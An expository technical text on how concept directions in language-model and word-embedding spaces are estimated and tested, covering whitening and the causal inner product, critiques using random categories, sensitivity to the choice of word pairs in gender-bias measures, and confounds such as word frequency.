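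The directions for two concepts can also have a cosine of 0.5 because the concepts share a component. Suppose that every verb's vector is the sum of a part for the verb itself and a part for its grammatical form. Subtracting *add* from *adds* then leaves the third-person part minus the base-form part, and subtracting *build* from *building* leaves the *-ing* part minus the base-form part. If the parts for the three forms are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between these differences is 0.5. When two lists have no words in common, overlap between their directions is therefore evidence that the concepts share a component, here the base form.

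The language contrasts behave as this account predicts. If every language has its own component, perpendicular to the others, two contrasts should overlap when they share a language and be perpendicular when they don't. Of the six pairs of contrasts, only English⇒French and German⇒Spanish share no language, and Park and colleagues found those two nearly perpendicular. They are still not causally separable on the strict definition, because no word is both English and German. Finding that two concepts are perpendicular therefore doesn't establish that they are separable, although the theory predicts that separable concepts will be perpendicular.

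Word lists that share French words would produce the same pattern, so the language block alone doesn't show which explanation is right. A researcher could estimate French⇒German from one set of French words and French⇒Spanish from a separate set, then check whether the overlap remains.

### The objection from random categories

Most values in the heatmap are near zero. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025), Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the perpendicular directions are a trivial result of whitening and the large number of dimensions. Their criticism covers both the 27-concept study and the later work by Park et al. on categories such as "animal" and "mammal".

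Golechha and colleagues reused the code from the later study on Gemma-2B with new lists of words. ChatGPT wrote one list, which sorted words into emotions such as joy, sadness and anger. Another list had five meaningless categories of about 100 words each, the first of which began with *toaster*, *penguin*, *jelly*, *cactus* and *submarine*. In the plots, the joy words were spread around zero on the sadness axis, where the researchers had expected negative values. The nonsense categories looked much like the animal categories, and so did categories computed from an untrained model's random vectors after the researchers whitened them.

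Golechha and colleagues also give a theoretical argument, which starts with a vocabulary of six letters in a six-dimensional space. Whitening can make all six vectors perpendicular, whatever their original angles. If *a*, *b* and *c* are labelled "bleggs" and the other three "rubes", and each blegg is given its own subtype, all the geometric relations that Park et al. predict for real hierarchies hold for these invented ones. Real models have more tokens than dimensions, about eight per dimension in LLaMA-2 and 125 in Gemma-2B, so whitening can't make all their vectors perpendicular. But random vectors in a space with that many dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, with typical cosines of 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. Golechha and colleagues conclude that a measured cosine would have to be clearly closer to zero than 1/√d to count as evidence.

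The experiments used categories of words, not counterfactual pairs, so they do not directly test the 27-by-27 comparison. The theoretical point carries over, however, and whitening makes it exact. Let x₁ to x_N be the whitened vectors of all N tokens, centred on zero. Their covariance matrix is the identity by construction, and it follows that

average of (xᵢ·xⱼ)² over all i and j = d

The average squared length is also d. If the lengths are all similar, the average squared cosine is about 1/d, whether the vectors are trained, random, or trained but assigned to the wrong words. Differences between randomly drawn tokens have the same typical cosine. Whitened vectors should produce a heatmap that is mostly near zero, so we learn very little about LLaMA-2 from one.

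However, whitening fixes only this average. It doesn't determine which directions depart from zero or by how much, so the blocks are more informative than the empty areas around them. The most informative result is that the causal inner product increased the overlap between English⇒French and the two other contrasts that involve French. Those values would have fallen if whitening only pushed directions apart.

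### The reply and its controls

*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, which objects to the study of categories, plotted the joy words without estimating a direction for joy. One of the study's authors replied in the comments on an earlier version that the plot therefore contained no information about the angle between joy and sadness. When both directions were estimated from the objection's own word lists, their cosine was 0.22. That is about ten times the chance level of 0.022 for Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions, so the two directions overlap, as those for two kinds of emotion might, rather than being perpendicular.

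The critics had expected a negative value because joy and sadness are opposites. The researchers later replied by email that the two are causally separable, so some contexts, such as a text that calls for some emotion word, should make both *sad* and *joy* more likely. The critics remained concerned about what this would mean for steering a model from one emotion to the other. The disagreement is mostly about whether to treat joy and sadness as two separate concepts or as opposite ends of a single direction, as they would be in a list of pairs.

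Park et al. also conceded that their original experiments had too few baselines, and they added several in a revised version, using 593 WordNet noun categories that each had at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. Their theory predicts that the difference between a category and its parent, such as mammal minus animal, is perpendicular to the parent. The cosines were close to zero, as predicted, and Park et al. intended the new baselines to show that chance would not produce this result.

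In the first baseline, a randomly chosen category took the parent's place, and the cosines were far from zero. This control is weaker than it looks. Lee and colleagues point out that if m is the vector for mammal and r is a random category's vector, m·r is close to zero in high dimensions, so

(m − r)·r = m·r − r·r ≈ −‖r‖²

which cannot be near zero. The baseline would have failed for any vectors whatsoever.

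A second baseline shuffled the vectors among tokens, so the categories kept their words but lost their meaning. The cosines were still close to zero. Park et al. attribute this to shared words, since every mammal is also on the list of animals. They then estimated each category from its own random 70% of the words, so that the parent's sample no longer included all of the child's words. The cosines stayed near zero for the real vectors but moved to around −0.2 for the shuffled ones. Lee and colleagues' criticism does not apply to this version, so it is the best evidence in the reply that the perpendicular relations reflect meaning.

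The same shuffling can show whether two categories have similar directions because they share words or because their vectors share a component. Park et al. compared the directions of all their noun categories. With the real vectors, related categories had similar directions, including siblings such as mammal and bird, which share a parent but few or no words. After shuffling, parents and children still had similar directions because they share words, but siblings became nearly perpendicular. The similarity between siblings must therefore come from something their real vectors share, presumably a component for "animal" in the case of mammal and bird.

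These controls were for nested categories. The 27-by-27 comparison of pairs has no such control, but shuffling the vectors while keeping the pair lists would provide one. Shuffling would remove overlap caused by common components but keep overlap caused by shared words, so the difference between the original and shuffled heatmaps would show how much of each block reflects the concepts.

### A matched-spectrum control

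Another test of the causal inner product is whether it helps with a task. Acharya and colleagues tried to transfer concept directions from one language to another. If a model represents gender similarly in English and French, a rotation that aligns the two languages should turn the English gender direction into the French one. They expected whitening to improve the alignment by removing distortions specific to each language.

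For each language, they computed a covariance matrix from that language's tokens alone. They whitened the source direction with the source language's matrix, rotated it, and reversed the whitening with the target language's matrix. They measured success by the cosine between the result and the direction computed in the target language itself. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with a rotation but no whitening.

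A covariance matrix specifies a set of perpendicular directions and the variance along each, and these variances are called its spectrum. The control replaced each covariance matrix with a fake one that had the same spectrum but random directions. If whitening helps because it uses the right directions, the fake matrices should do worse.

| | Real covariance | Fake covariance |
|---|---|---|
| Better than no whitening | 50.3% | 51.0% |
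| Average gain in cosine | 0.0009 | 0.0010 |

The test covered 17 models and four language pairs, with five random versions of the fake matrices. The difference between the two columns was not significant (p = 0.95). Acharya and colleagues conclude that the particular directions in the covariance matrix gave no measurable advantage, and that any benefit probably comes from damping the directions with the most variance.

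Whitening hardly helped, though. Both kinds beat no whitening about half the time, as expected by chance, and a gain of 0.001 in cosine is negligible. We can learn little about why one method might work by comparing two that both fail. The experiment also used internal vectors and a separate matrix for each language, whereas Park and colleagues used unembedding vectors and one matrix for the whole vocabulary. The result is evidence against using the causal inner product to transfer concepts between languages, but the experiment did not test whether separable concepts are perpendicular.

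Recomputing the 27-by-27 comparison with the control's fake matrices would show whether the blocks and the overlap between French contrasts depend on the real directions of Σ or would appear with any matrix of the same spectrum.

### Twenty-eight language contrasts

Marinov and colleagues made the same comparison for their 28 language contrasts and three other concepts in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. The 28 contrasts form 378 pairs. The two contrasts share a language in 168 of these pairs and don't in the other 210.

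Most pairs of contrasts with no language in common were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product. Marinov and colleagues accept that whitening in a high-dimensional space can produce this result by itself, so they focus on the exceptions. The exceptions tended to involve related languages, which they take as a sign that the overlap reflects linguistic similarity and not noise. Contrasts involving German also overlapped with capitalisation, as they had in LLaMA-2.

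Looking at the exceptions is the right response to the objection, since exceptions due to chance would not follow language families. But related languages also share words such as *casa*, so *maison*–*casa* could appear in the list for French⇒Spanish and *Haus*–*casa* in the list for German⇒Italian. The two contrasts have no language in common, but both pairs end in the same token, so their differences have a cosine of about 0.5 even if the other words are unrelated. The closer two languages are, the more often this will happen. Shared tokens could therefore look like an effect of linguistic similarity, and removing them from the lists would be a simple check.

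Marinov and colleagues also found larger values for languages that the models represent poorly, probably because of limited training data. They judged the pattern from heatmaps, so it's hard to tell how much of the overlap reflects similarity between languages rather than the amount of data. Correlating the values with a published measure of language distance, while controlling for the amount of training text, would separate the two better.

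In a further analysis, the four Germanic languages formed a tetrahedron roughly perpendicular to the direction for the Germanic family. The Romance languages showed a similar pattern. The shape is weak evidence, because four points in a high-dimensional space form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane, and Golechha and colleagues obtained similar shapes from nonsense categories. The distances between the corners are more informative. Marinov and colleagues report that more closely related languages lay closer together, which a random arrangement would not produce, although shared spellings could contribute here too.

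## How the choice of pairs changes the result

Park and colleagues computed each of their 27 directions from one list of pairs. Another researcher could compile an equally reasonable list for the same concept and get a different direction. Most evidence about the size of this effect comes from studies of gender in static word embeddings, published between 2016 and 2021. The geometry behind these results applies to any vectors, but the figures come from word2vec and GloVe, and current language models may do better or worse. Several studies from 2026 examine language models, mostly using pairs of sentences or questions instead of single words.

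### The ten gender pairs of 2016

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, set out to measure and remove gender stereotypes in word2vec's Google News vectors. They defined gender with ten word pairs. Three are pronouns (*she*–*he*, *her*–*his* and *herself*–*himself*), two are family terms (*mother*–*father* and *daughter*–*son*) and one is a pair of first names (*Mary*–*John*). The other four are the general terms *woman*–*man*, *girl*–*boy*, *female*–*male* and *gal*–*guy*.

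Crowd workers suggested words that are gendered by definition, such as *waitress*, and the pairs were tested on the 50 most frequent female and 50 most frequent male suggestions. A pair classified a word correctly if the word's vector was closer to the vector of the pair's word of the same gender. *Herself*–*himself* and *daughter*–*son* each classified 93% of the words correctly, while *Mary*–*John* classified 75% correctly.

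Bolukbasi and colleagues acknowledge that the difference vectors for their ten word pairs are not parallel, partly because some of the words have other uses. *Man*, for example, can also mean people in general or be a verb. To reduce the influence of any one pair, they rescaled the ten differences to length 1 and took their first principal component, which explained far more of the variation than any other component. They then removed this component from words that should be gender-neutral, such as *nurse*.

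Bolukbasi et al. (2016) ranked occupations from *homemaker* to *maestro* using only the *she*–*he* pair, because both words are frequent and have few other meanings. To correct the stereotypes, they used the combined direction from ten pairs.

*On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) still uses the list, building a gender direction for language models from nine of the pairs and leaving out *Mary*–*John* to avoid first names. Because a model's internal vector for a word changes with the context, the study averages each word's vectors over 6,000 Wikipedia sentences, half that originally contained the word and half in which it replaces its partner.

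First names alone can also give a usable direction. Dev and Phillips (2019), in *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors*, used ten male and ten female names. Pairing them at random and applying the same kind of principal component analysis gave an imprecise result. Subtracting one group's average from the other's, which does not depend on the pairing, worked better. This direction sorted strongly gendered words much as the direction from word pairs did, with *homemaker* towards the female end and *policeman* towards the male.

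### Ten pairs and 320 professions

Agreement is much weaker for words in general. Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, scored 320 professions with each of the ten pairs separately, using the same Google News vectors. For a profession w, a female word x and a male word y, they compared three scores:

- The cosine difference is cos(w, x) − cos(w, y), which is positive if the profession is closer to the female word.
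- The projection is w·(x − y)/‖x − y‖, which measures how far the profession lies along a direction computed from that one pair.
- The neighbour score takes the 100 gender-neutral words nearest to the profession and subtracts the share that lean male from the share that lean female.

| Score | Agreement on male or female (kappa) | Switches of pair that change the score by more than one standard deviation |
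|---|---|---|
| Cosine difference | 0.45 | 69% |
| Projection | 0.42 | 66% |
| Neighbour score | 0.29 | 71% |

Kappa measures agreement, with 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. If each pair labelled half the professions female, a kappa of 0.45 would mean that two pairs gave the same label to about 72% of them. The projection score labels *surgeon* male with *she*–*he* and female with *woman*–*man*. Only about a quarter of the professions had the same sign with all ten pairs on the first two scores, and fewer than 15% did on the neighbour score.

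The standard deviation in the last column describes the scores of 48,088 frequent words across all ten pairs. Two unrelated draws from a bell curve differ by more than one standard deviation only 48% of the time, so the observed changes are surprisingly large. Professions may have more extreme scores than other words, or some pairs may shift most professions' scores in the same direction, which would flip many signs but leave the order of the professions almost unchanged. Comparing the rankings would distinguish these explanations.

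Zhang and colleagues also repeated the scoring with each pair capitalised, such as *She*–*He* for *she*–*he*. In two further tests, they checked whether the pairs give the expected gender for 26 animal names, such as *lioness* and *rooster*, and for 58 words for character traits, such as *assertive* and *compassionate*. The traits come from a 1974 psychological inventory of qualities that society considers desirable in men or in women. The table shows Zhang and colleagues' results for the cosine difference next to the crowd-word accuracies from Bolukbasi and colleagues.

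| Pair | Crowd's gendered words | Animals (kappa) | Traits (kappa) | Agreement with its capitalised form (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *she*–*he* | 92% | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| *her*–*his* | 84% | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| *woman*–*man* | 90% | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.56 |
| *Mary*–*John* | 75% | 0.54 | −0.03 | 0.32 |
| *herself*–*himself* | 93% | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| *daughter*–*son* | 93% | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.28 |
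| *mother*–*father* | 91% | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| *gal*–*guy* | 85% | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| *girl*–*boy* | 90% | 0.54 | −0.08 | 0.49 |
| *female*–*male* | 84% | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.38 |

No pair does best on every test. *Mother*–*father* is the best pair for traits but one of the worst for animals, while *girl*–*boy* is among the best for animals but no better than chance for traits. *Female*–*male*, which names the concept, is close to chance on both. One animal name changes kappa by about 0.08, so small differences in the animal column mean little.

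The directions estimated from *gal*–*guy* and *Gal*–*Guy* agree on the gender associations of the professions barely more often than chance, even though capitalisation should not change a word's gender. Capitalisation may also matter for language models, whose vocabularies often have separate tokens for *she* and *She*.

The score also depends on the form of the scored word. By the cosine difference with *she*–*he*, *surgeon* is male but *surgeons* is female. When a score changes after switching lists, researchers should therefore check how much it changes when only the form of the scored word varies.

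Analogy questions are a poor way to detect a badly chosen pair. Zhang and colleagues took 550 word pairs unrelated to gender and asked "*man* is to x as *woman* is to what?", using the first word of each pair as x. The nearest-word search still returned the second word 22% of the time, and 76% of the time for plurals, such as *apples* for *apple*. A gender pair can therefore appear to work as a pair for grammatical number.

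### Why similar pairs give different answers

The ten gender differences are fairly similar by the standards of word vectors. Zhang and colleagues report an average cosine of 0.5 between two of them, compared with 0.00 for random pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.09. But a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, which leaves plenty of room for words that score positive with one pair and negative with the other. If word vectors pointed equally in all directions, the share of words that change sign would be the angle divided by 180 degrees:

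60° / 180° = 1/3

Earlier researchers had given *man*–*woman* and *king*–*queen* as an example of pairs similar enough to be interchangeable. Replacing one pair with the other reversed the sign of the projection for 91 of the 320 professions, or 28%. The kappa of 0.45 implies a slightly lower share, about 27%. Pairs whose differences were more parallel gave the same sign for more professions.

The angle between directions estimated from different lists also matters when researchers test whether two concepts are causally separable. If one list gives a gender direction exactly perpendicular to the English⇒French direction, and a second list gives a gender direction 60 degrees from the first, the second gender direction could lie anywhere between 30 and 150 degrees from English⇒French. In thousands of dimensions, random errors would rarely produce such extremes, but a bias shared by the second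 list's pairs could. A near-zero cosine from one list therefore does not guarantee a near-zero cosine from another.

### Lists for other concepts

Gender is relatively easy to pair because English has many words with male and female forms. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) looked beyond gender, collecting 178 sets of words from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias. The sets cover gender, race and other categories such as unpleasantness and domestic work. Most sets are one side of a contrast, such as a list of female words.

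Many of the papers took their words from several sources. Seven derived words from a body of text, seven reused earlier lists, and six borrowed from psychology and other social sciences. Five used words the researchers chose themselves, three used dictionaries and similar resources, two used crowd workers, and two used population data such as census records. The ten pairs of 2016 come from one of the papers whose lists are reused most often. Reuse makes results easier to compare, but a word that is common in one collection of text may be rare or mean something else in another.

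Some sets include words that already carry the association being tested. A set for domestic work includes *mom* and *mum*, so a study using it to test whether women are associated with domestic work would partly measure the choice of words.

Antoniak and Mimno trained word2vec on several small collections, including reviews of romance novels and reviews of history and biography. They measured how close each of six published sets of female words was to a set of unpleasant words. The two genres hardly differed with some sets but differed greatly with others. A scholar asking which genre portrays women more negatively could therefore reach different conclusions depending on which published set they used.

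They group the causes of such instability by where they arise:

- The definition of the concept may be too narrow, too broad or itself a stereotype.
- Individual words may differ in frequency or part of speech.
- The sets may differ in size, in how the researcher pairs their words, or in how similar the two sides are.

The effect of shuffling the pairs varied by concept. Shuffled gender pairs had no dominant principal component. For pairs about social class, such as *richest*–*poorest*, the first principal component explained more of the variation after shuffling than before. This sensitivity to pairing is a problem for principal component analysis but not for the average difference.

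To quantify how well a list works, Antoniak and Mimno propose a measure called coherence. They compute a direction from two sets of words, rank the whole vocabulary by its cosine with that direction, and take the difference between the average ranks of the two sets. After rescaling, coherence is near 1 if the sets lie at opposite ends of the vocabulary and near 0 if they overlap. These are four of the published contrasts, measured in vectors from Wikipedia articles:

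| First set | Second set | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| *executive*, *management*, *professional* … | *home*, *parents*, *children* … | 0.933 |
| *sister*, *mother*, *aunt* … | *brother*, *father*, *uncle* … | 0.909 |
| *countrywoman*, *sororal*, *witches* … | *countryman*, *fraternal*, *wizards* … | 0.375 |
| Black surnames: *harris*, *robinson*, *howard* … | White surnames: *harris*, *nelson*, *robinson* … | 0.050 |

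The second and third rows are both gender lists, but one separates its words far better than the other. Low coherence is a useful warning, but high coherence is weaker evidence because the same words determine the direction and then test it, and because it shows only that two groups lie apart, not that they differ in a single concept. In vectors from newspaper articles, an artificial contrast between the groups *shop*, *restaurant*, *kitchen* and *sports*, *soccer*, *football* had a coherence that rounded to 1.000.

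Van der Togt, Tiyavorabun and colleagues (2022) repeated the study in *[Re] Badder Seeds* and reproduced most of its results, including the wide variation between female word sets. The original code was not available, so they wrote their own and relied on a long email exchange with Antoniak for missing details. They could not match the original vocabulary sizes.

A direction can also depend a lot on details other than the list of pairs. In the original study, the words at the female end of the gender direction in the newspaper vectors were *herself*, *ms*, *her*, *she* and *pregnant*. In the replication, which used the same gender pairs and newspaper, that end included *pregnant*, *gender* and *she* but also *food*, *graduation* and *prescription*. The male end contained baseball terms in both studies.

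### Which results are reliable

Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, separated several sources of instability. They took 23 gender pairs from two earlier studies and trained word2vec and GloVe on three collections of text. They trained 32 versions of each combination, differing only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training.

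Changing the seed usually made little difference, although results were less stable for rare words than for common ones, and for plural pairs such as *boys*–*girls* than for singular pairs such as *boy*–*girl*. Changing the formula mattered much more. Du and colleagues compared the same three scores as Zhang and colleagues and found generally low consistency between them. Scores for individual words still correlated at 0.84 to 0.92 across formulas, so part of the disagreement may be more about the scores' size than their order.

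For the choice of pair, the results at first seem to contradict Zhang and colleagues. Du and colleagues found that the 23 pairs together had acceptable internal consistency, which they measured with Cronbach's alpha. This statistic, common in psychology, indicates how well a set of test questions measures the same thing, and researchers usually accept values of 0.7 or more. If the scores from all pairs vary equally and have an average correlation of r with one another, then for 23 pairs

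alpha = 23r / (1 + 22r)

With 23 pairs, an alpha of 0.7 requires an average correlation of only 0.09 between pairs, so the combined score can be consistent even when any two pairs agree weakly. Adding the same amount to every word's score also leaves alpha unchanged, but it can change the signs that Zhang and colleagues counted. The two studies are therefore compatible, and together they support using many pairs instead of one.

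Du and colleagues studied only static embeddings. They did not test whether the scores measure gender bias correctly, and the scores from a list can be consistent but wrong.

### How much averaging helps

Zhang and colleagues tested pairs one at a time, so their results overstate how unstable a direction is when computed from a whole list. The simple model used earlier to estimate how many pairs are enough can also be used to predict how much the directions from two separate lists of the same length would differ. The table shows the expected share of words whose projections change sign when one list replaces the other. The calculation assumes that word vectors are spread evenly across all directions and that the pairs' errors are independent.

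| Pairs in each list | Average cosine of 0.5 between pairs | Average cosine of 0.09 between pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 47% |
| 4 | 20% | 41% |
| 11 | 13% | 33% |
| 63 | 6% | 17% |

The first column of percentages uses the average cosine for the ten gender pairs in word2vec, and the second uses c = 0.3, the illustrative value from the earlier calculation. With the word2vec average, 11 pairs remove more than half of the disagreement. At c = 0.3, a list of 11 pairs is no more dependable than a single gender pair in word2vec.

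Averaging can also change the size of a finding without changing its sign. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether masculine words tend to be more abstract than feminine ones. For 23,961 Chinese words, the correlation between masculinity and concreteness was −0.111 with a gender direction from five pairs and −0.193 with one from ten. Both correlations support the hypothesis, but the second is about 1.7 times as strong. Their 95% confidence intervals (−0.123 to −0.098 and −0.205 to −0.181) do not overlap, because they account for sampling error in the rated words but not for the choice of pairs.

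The more serious limit is that averaging cancels only errors that vary from pair to pair. Noël (2026) shows this in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* for the direction meant to represent whether a language model recognises that it is being tested. Noël placed identical tasks inside two kinds of prompt, one announcing an evaluation and the other describing ordinary use, and took the difference between the average internal vectors for each kind. Six wordings of each kind gave 36 versions of the contrast.

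Two directions estimated from the same wording but separate halves of the tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different wordings had an average cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Adding tasks would not have reduced this difference, since a single task already gave nearly the same direction as the full set. When Noël changed only the wording for ordinary use, the correlation between model size and score across four models ranged from +0.94 to −0.82, so the wording determined whether larger models appeared more or less aware of being tested.

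Word lists don't share a prompt, so the contrast between the two cosines would probably be less extreme. The pairs in a list can still be constructed the same way, like the English–French pairs that GPT-4 wrote, and agreement within such a list doesn't show how well it would agree with a list from a dictionary. The reasons particular pairs mislead in the same way are a separate problem from the instability of small samples.

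### Checks a study can run

The simplest way to check whether a result depends on any single pair is to drop one pair at a time and recompute the result, such as the cosine between the gender and language directions. This works even for a list of four pairs. It differs from the leave-one-out projection, which tests whether the dropped pair agrees with the others.

*Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, 2026) tests how the choice of word pair affects the moral judgments of eight language models in six languages. Its pairs are opposing terms in a question, such as *wrong*/*right* and *oppose*/*support*, and do not define vector directions. The models judged up to 105 short stories per language. When the answers were labelled options, the story scores from two different pairs had a median correlation of 0.82 for the same model and language. The scores from two different models had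 a median correlation of 0.72 for the same pair and language, so the wording mattered almost as much as the model.

Huang and colleagues compared each model with itself across languages, then repeated the comparison 22 times, leaving out a different pair each time. They plotted each result beside the result for all pairs. They also split the pairs into two groups and compared the story scores from each. A word-pair study could present its directions in the same way.

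Bootstrap resampling changes more of the list at once. The researcher randomly draws pairs from the original list, with replacement, to make a new list of the same length, then recomputes the direction. This is done hundreds of times. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports 200 resamples for directions representing moral concepts. In the model's early layers, the resampled directions had an average cosine of 0.74 to 0.80 with the original. In the middle and late layers, the average was above 0.80, the paper's threshold for stability. The concepts were furthest apart in one of the early layers, and the paper advises caution about that result because the directions there were less stable.

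Like the agreement between Braun's subsets, these cosines are somewhat too high, because each resample overlaps with the original data. Very short lists are also a problem, because a resample of a four-pair list contains fewer than three different pairs on average, and about one in 64 consists of the same pair four times.

Comparing two halves of a list, as Henry did, avoids the overlap. Said, Oguntade and colleagues did this in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026), testing four language models with 100 pairs of messages in each of three languages. Each pair had a pleased and an annoyed message about the same topic. The cosine between the two halves' directions ranged from 0.74 to 0.87 for English, 0.59 to 0.76 for Hausa and 0.10 to 0.40 for Yoruba. Even in the least consistent case, a classifier identified the sentiment with 62.5% accuracy,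 above the 50% expected by chance, so classification accuracy could not have shown that the Yoruba direction was unstable.

Said and colleagues kept all pairs on a topic in the same half, so that the halves could not agree merely because they shared a topic. For a list of gender pairs, the equivalent precaution would be to keep *mother*–*father* and *grandmother*–*grandfather* together. Halves also understate the reliability of the full list. If they have a cosine of r, the standard correction for two full-length lists is

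2r / (1 + r)

so a cosine of 0.75 between halves becomes about 0.86. The correction assumes that the errors are independent.

High agreement between the directions estimated from two halves of a dataset does not show that they capture the intended concept. In one model's early layer, the directions from the two halves of the Yoruba data had a cosine similarity of 0.94, but the sentiment direction was almost identical to the direction that separates long sentences from short ones, so it mainly measured length. Testing a second list of pairs from a different source may reveal such errors, if that list does not have the same fault.

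The *test_anchors* function in the R package text2map measures how parallel the vector differences are across a list of word pairs. Its documentation cites a 2023 study by Boutyline and Johnston, which found that this measure predicted a direction's accuracy better than other reliability measures did. Using the measure to discard pairs is riskier, because pairs chosen for parallel differences will naturally appear to share a direction. A researcher who selects pairs this way needs other pairs to test the result.

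Other researchers can run all of these checks more easily if the full list is public. When Antoniak and Mimno collected their 178 sets, they found some only inside program code, and different sources for the same project sometimes contradicted each other. In one case they could not find the complete list. They recommend publishing every word with its source and the reason for including it, and comparing the results with those from alternative lists.

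## Hidden attributes that change along with the concept

The two words of a pair often differ in more than the intended concept. *April* and *avril* differ in capitalization as well as language. *He* and *she* differ in gender, but *he* is also more than three times as common in the English Wikipedia. When an extra difference goes the same way in many pairs, averaging does not remove it, and it biases the estimated concept direction.

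Let v be the true direction of the concept and u the direction of a hidden attribute. Suppose that both have length 1 and that they are perpendicular. If every pair shifts the concept and a fraction s of the pairs also shift the attribute, the average difference is

v + s u + (average of the random remainders)

The last term shrinks towards zero as the list grows, so the estimate tends to v + s u. Its length is √(1 + s²), and its cosine with the true direction is

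1 / √(1 + s²)

The cosine between the estimated and true concept directions is 0.89 if half the pairs shift the attribute and 0.71 if all of them do, which means errors of about 27 and 45 degrees. Adding more pairs of the same kind does not reduce these errors.

The table shows the cosine between the estimate and the true direction when the simple model used earlier for the number of pairs also includes a hidden attribute. The value of c is still 0.3, and the attribute's shift is as long as the concept's.

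| Pairs | No hidden attribute | Attribute in half the pairs | Attribute in every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| 11 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| 63 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.71 |

With four pairs, random error is so large that the attribute hardly matters. With 63, the attribute can be the main source of error.

Consistency checks don't catch this problem, because a shared attribute makes the pairs' differences more similar. In the same model, the average cosine between two pairs' differences rises from 0.09 to about 0.17 when every pair shifts the attribute. A contaminated list can therefore pass the leave-one-out test, or a comparison of two halves, more easily than a clean one. A shared attribute can also make the estimated directions of two independent concepts overlap. If v and w are perpendicular but both lists shift u in every pair, the estimates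 v + u and w + u have a cosine of 0.5.

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, deliberately introduced a hidden attribute, topic. They computed steering vectors for ten concepts from example texts, using one dataset with a natural mix of topics and another of the same size with about 90% of its examples from a single topic group. With the skewed data, the average-based direction had a cosine of 0.849 with the direction of that topic, so its cosine with any direction perpendicular to the topic could be at most 0.53. The steering score, which combines expression of the concept, relevance and fluency on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Most researchers would not accept a 90% skew in topic, but word lists often have attributes that change in every pair.

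### Words with more than one sense

A single word pair rarely identifies a single concept. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, point out that *king* and *queen* can represent the contrast between male and female, between words beginning with *k* and *q*, or between neighbouring playing cards. The difference between their vectors may reflect all three contrasts.

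Most of this ambiguity is only noise in a list of pairs. *King*–*queen* could also be a pair of playing cards or a change of first letter from *k* to *q*, but *man*–*woman* fits neither reading, so these readings matter less as the list grows. Ambiguity becomes a bias when the same second sense occurs throughout the list, as with English past forms. *Accepted* is a past tense in "she accepted the offer", a participle in "she has accepted it" and close to an adjective in "an accepted method". Nearly every regular verb has this overlap, so a direction from pairs like *accept*–*accepted* represents some mixture of the three uses, and adding more regular verbs would not separate them.

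Nguyen and Leng address this by using contrasting prompts instead of single words. They run the prompts through the model, subtract the internal vectors, rescale the differences and add them up. The text around a word can then make clear which sense is meant. But prompts have their own hidden attributes, such as topic and length, although these may be easier to control.

### Word frequency

Word frequency is the hidden attribute with the most evidence. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues, 2023) reports counts of common gender words in the English Wikipedia. The table's last column is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the female word's count to the male word's.

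| Pair | Male word | Female word | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *he*, *she* | 11,815,189 | 3,517,570 | −1.21 |
| *his*, *her* | 9,603,118 | 3,720,408 | −0.95 |
| *man*, *woman* | 443,881 | 236,954 | −0.63 |
| *son*, *daughter* | 541,828 | 294,043 | −0.61 |
| *brother*, *sister* | 287,544 | 179,511 | −0.47 |
| *boy*, *girl* | 124,326 | 141,616 | +0.13 |
| *male*, *female* | 181,471 | 282,159 | +0.44 |

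The female word is rarer in five of the seven pairs, and the average log ratio is −0.47. If the vectors encode frequency, a male⇒female direction from this list would therefore also point from common words to rarer ones.

They do in current language models. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, examined models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia families, with 0.4 billion to 405 billion parameters. In each, they found a single direction d such that

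γ(y)·d ≈ log(frequency of y) + constant

The direction d was fitted by least squares to the unembedding vectors and to token counts from the Pile, a large text collection, using the most frequent 70% of the vocabulary. In Pythia's published intermediate versions, the direction was absent before training and appeared within a few thousand steps.

For a counterfactual pair, the constant cancels:

(γ(queen) − γ(king))·d ≈ log(frequency of *queen* / frequency of *king*)

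The log ratios in the table are thus rough predictions of how far each gender difference extends along the frequency direction. They are rough because the fit is approximate and Wikipedia is only part of a model's training data.

Liu and colleagues also found that the frequency gradient is prominent in the first two principal components of every model they studied. Whitening shrinks those directions, which reduces the weight of frequency without removing it. This probably explains why the causal inner product reduced the overlap between frequent⇒infrequent and unrelated concepts in LLaMA-2.

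In static word embeddings, word frequency alone can make words appear gendered. Valentini and colleagues shuffled all the words of Wikipedia, which kept each word's frequency but made its context meaningless. They trained word2vec and GloVe on five shuffled versions and scored each word by its similarity to the female words minus its similarity to the male words. Frequent words were still closer to the male words in both models, and rare words were closer to the female words in GloVe. Shuffling removes any real gender association, so the scores must come from frequency.

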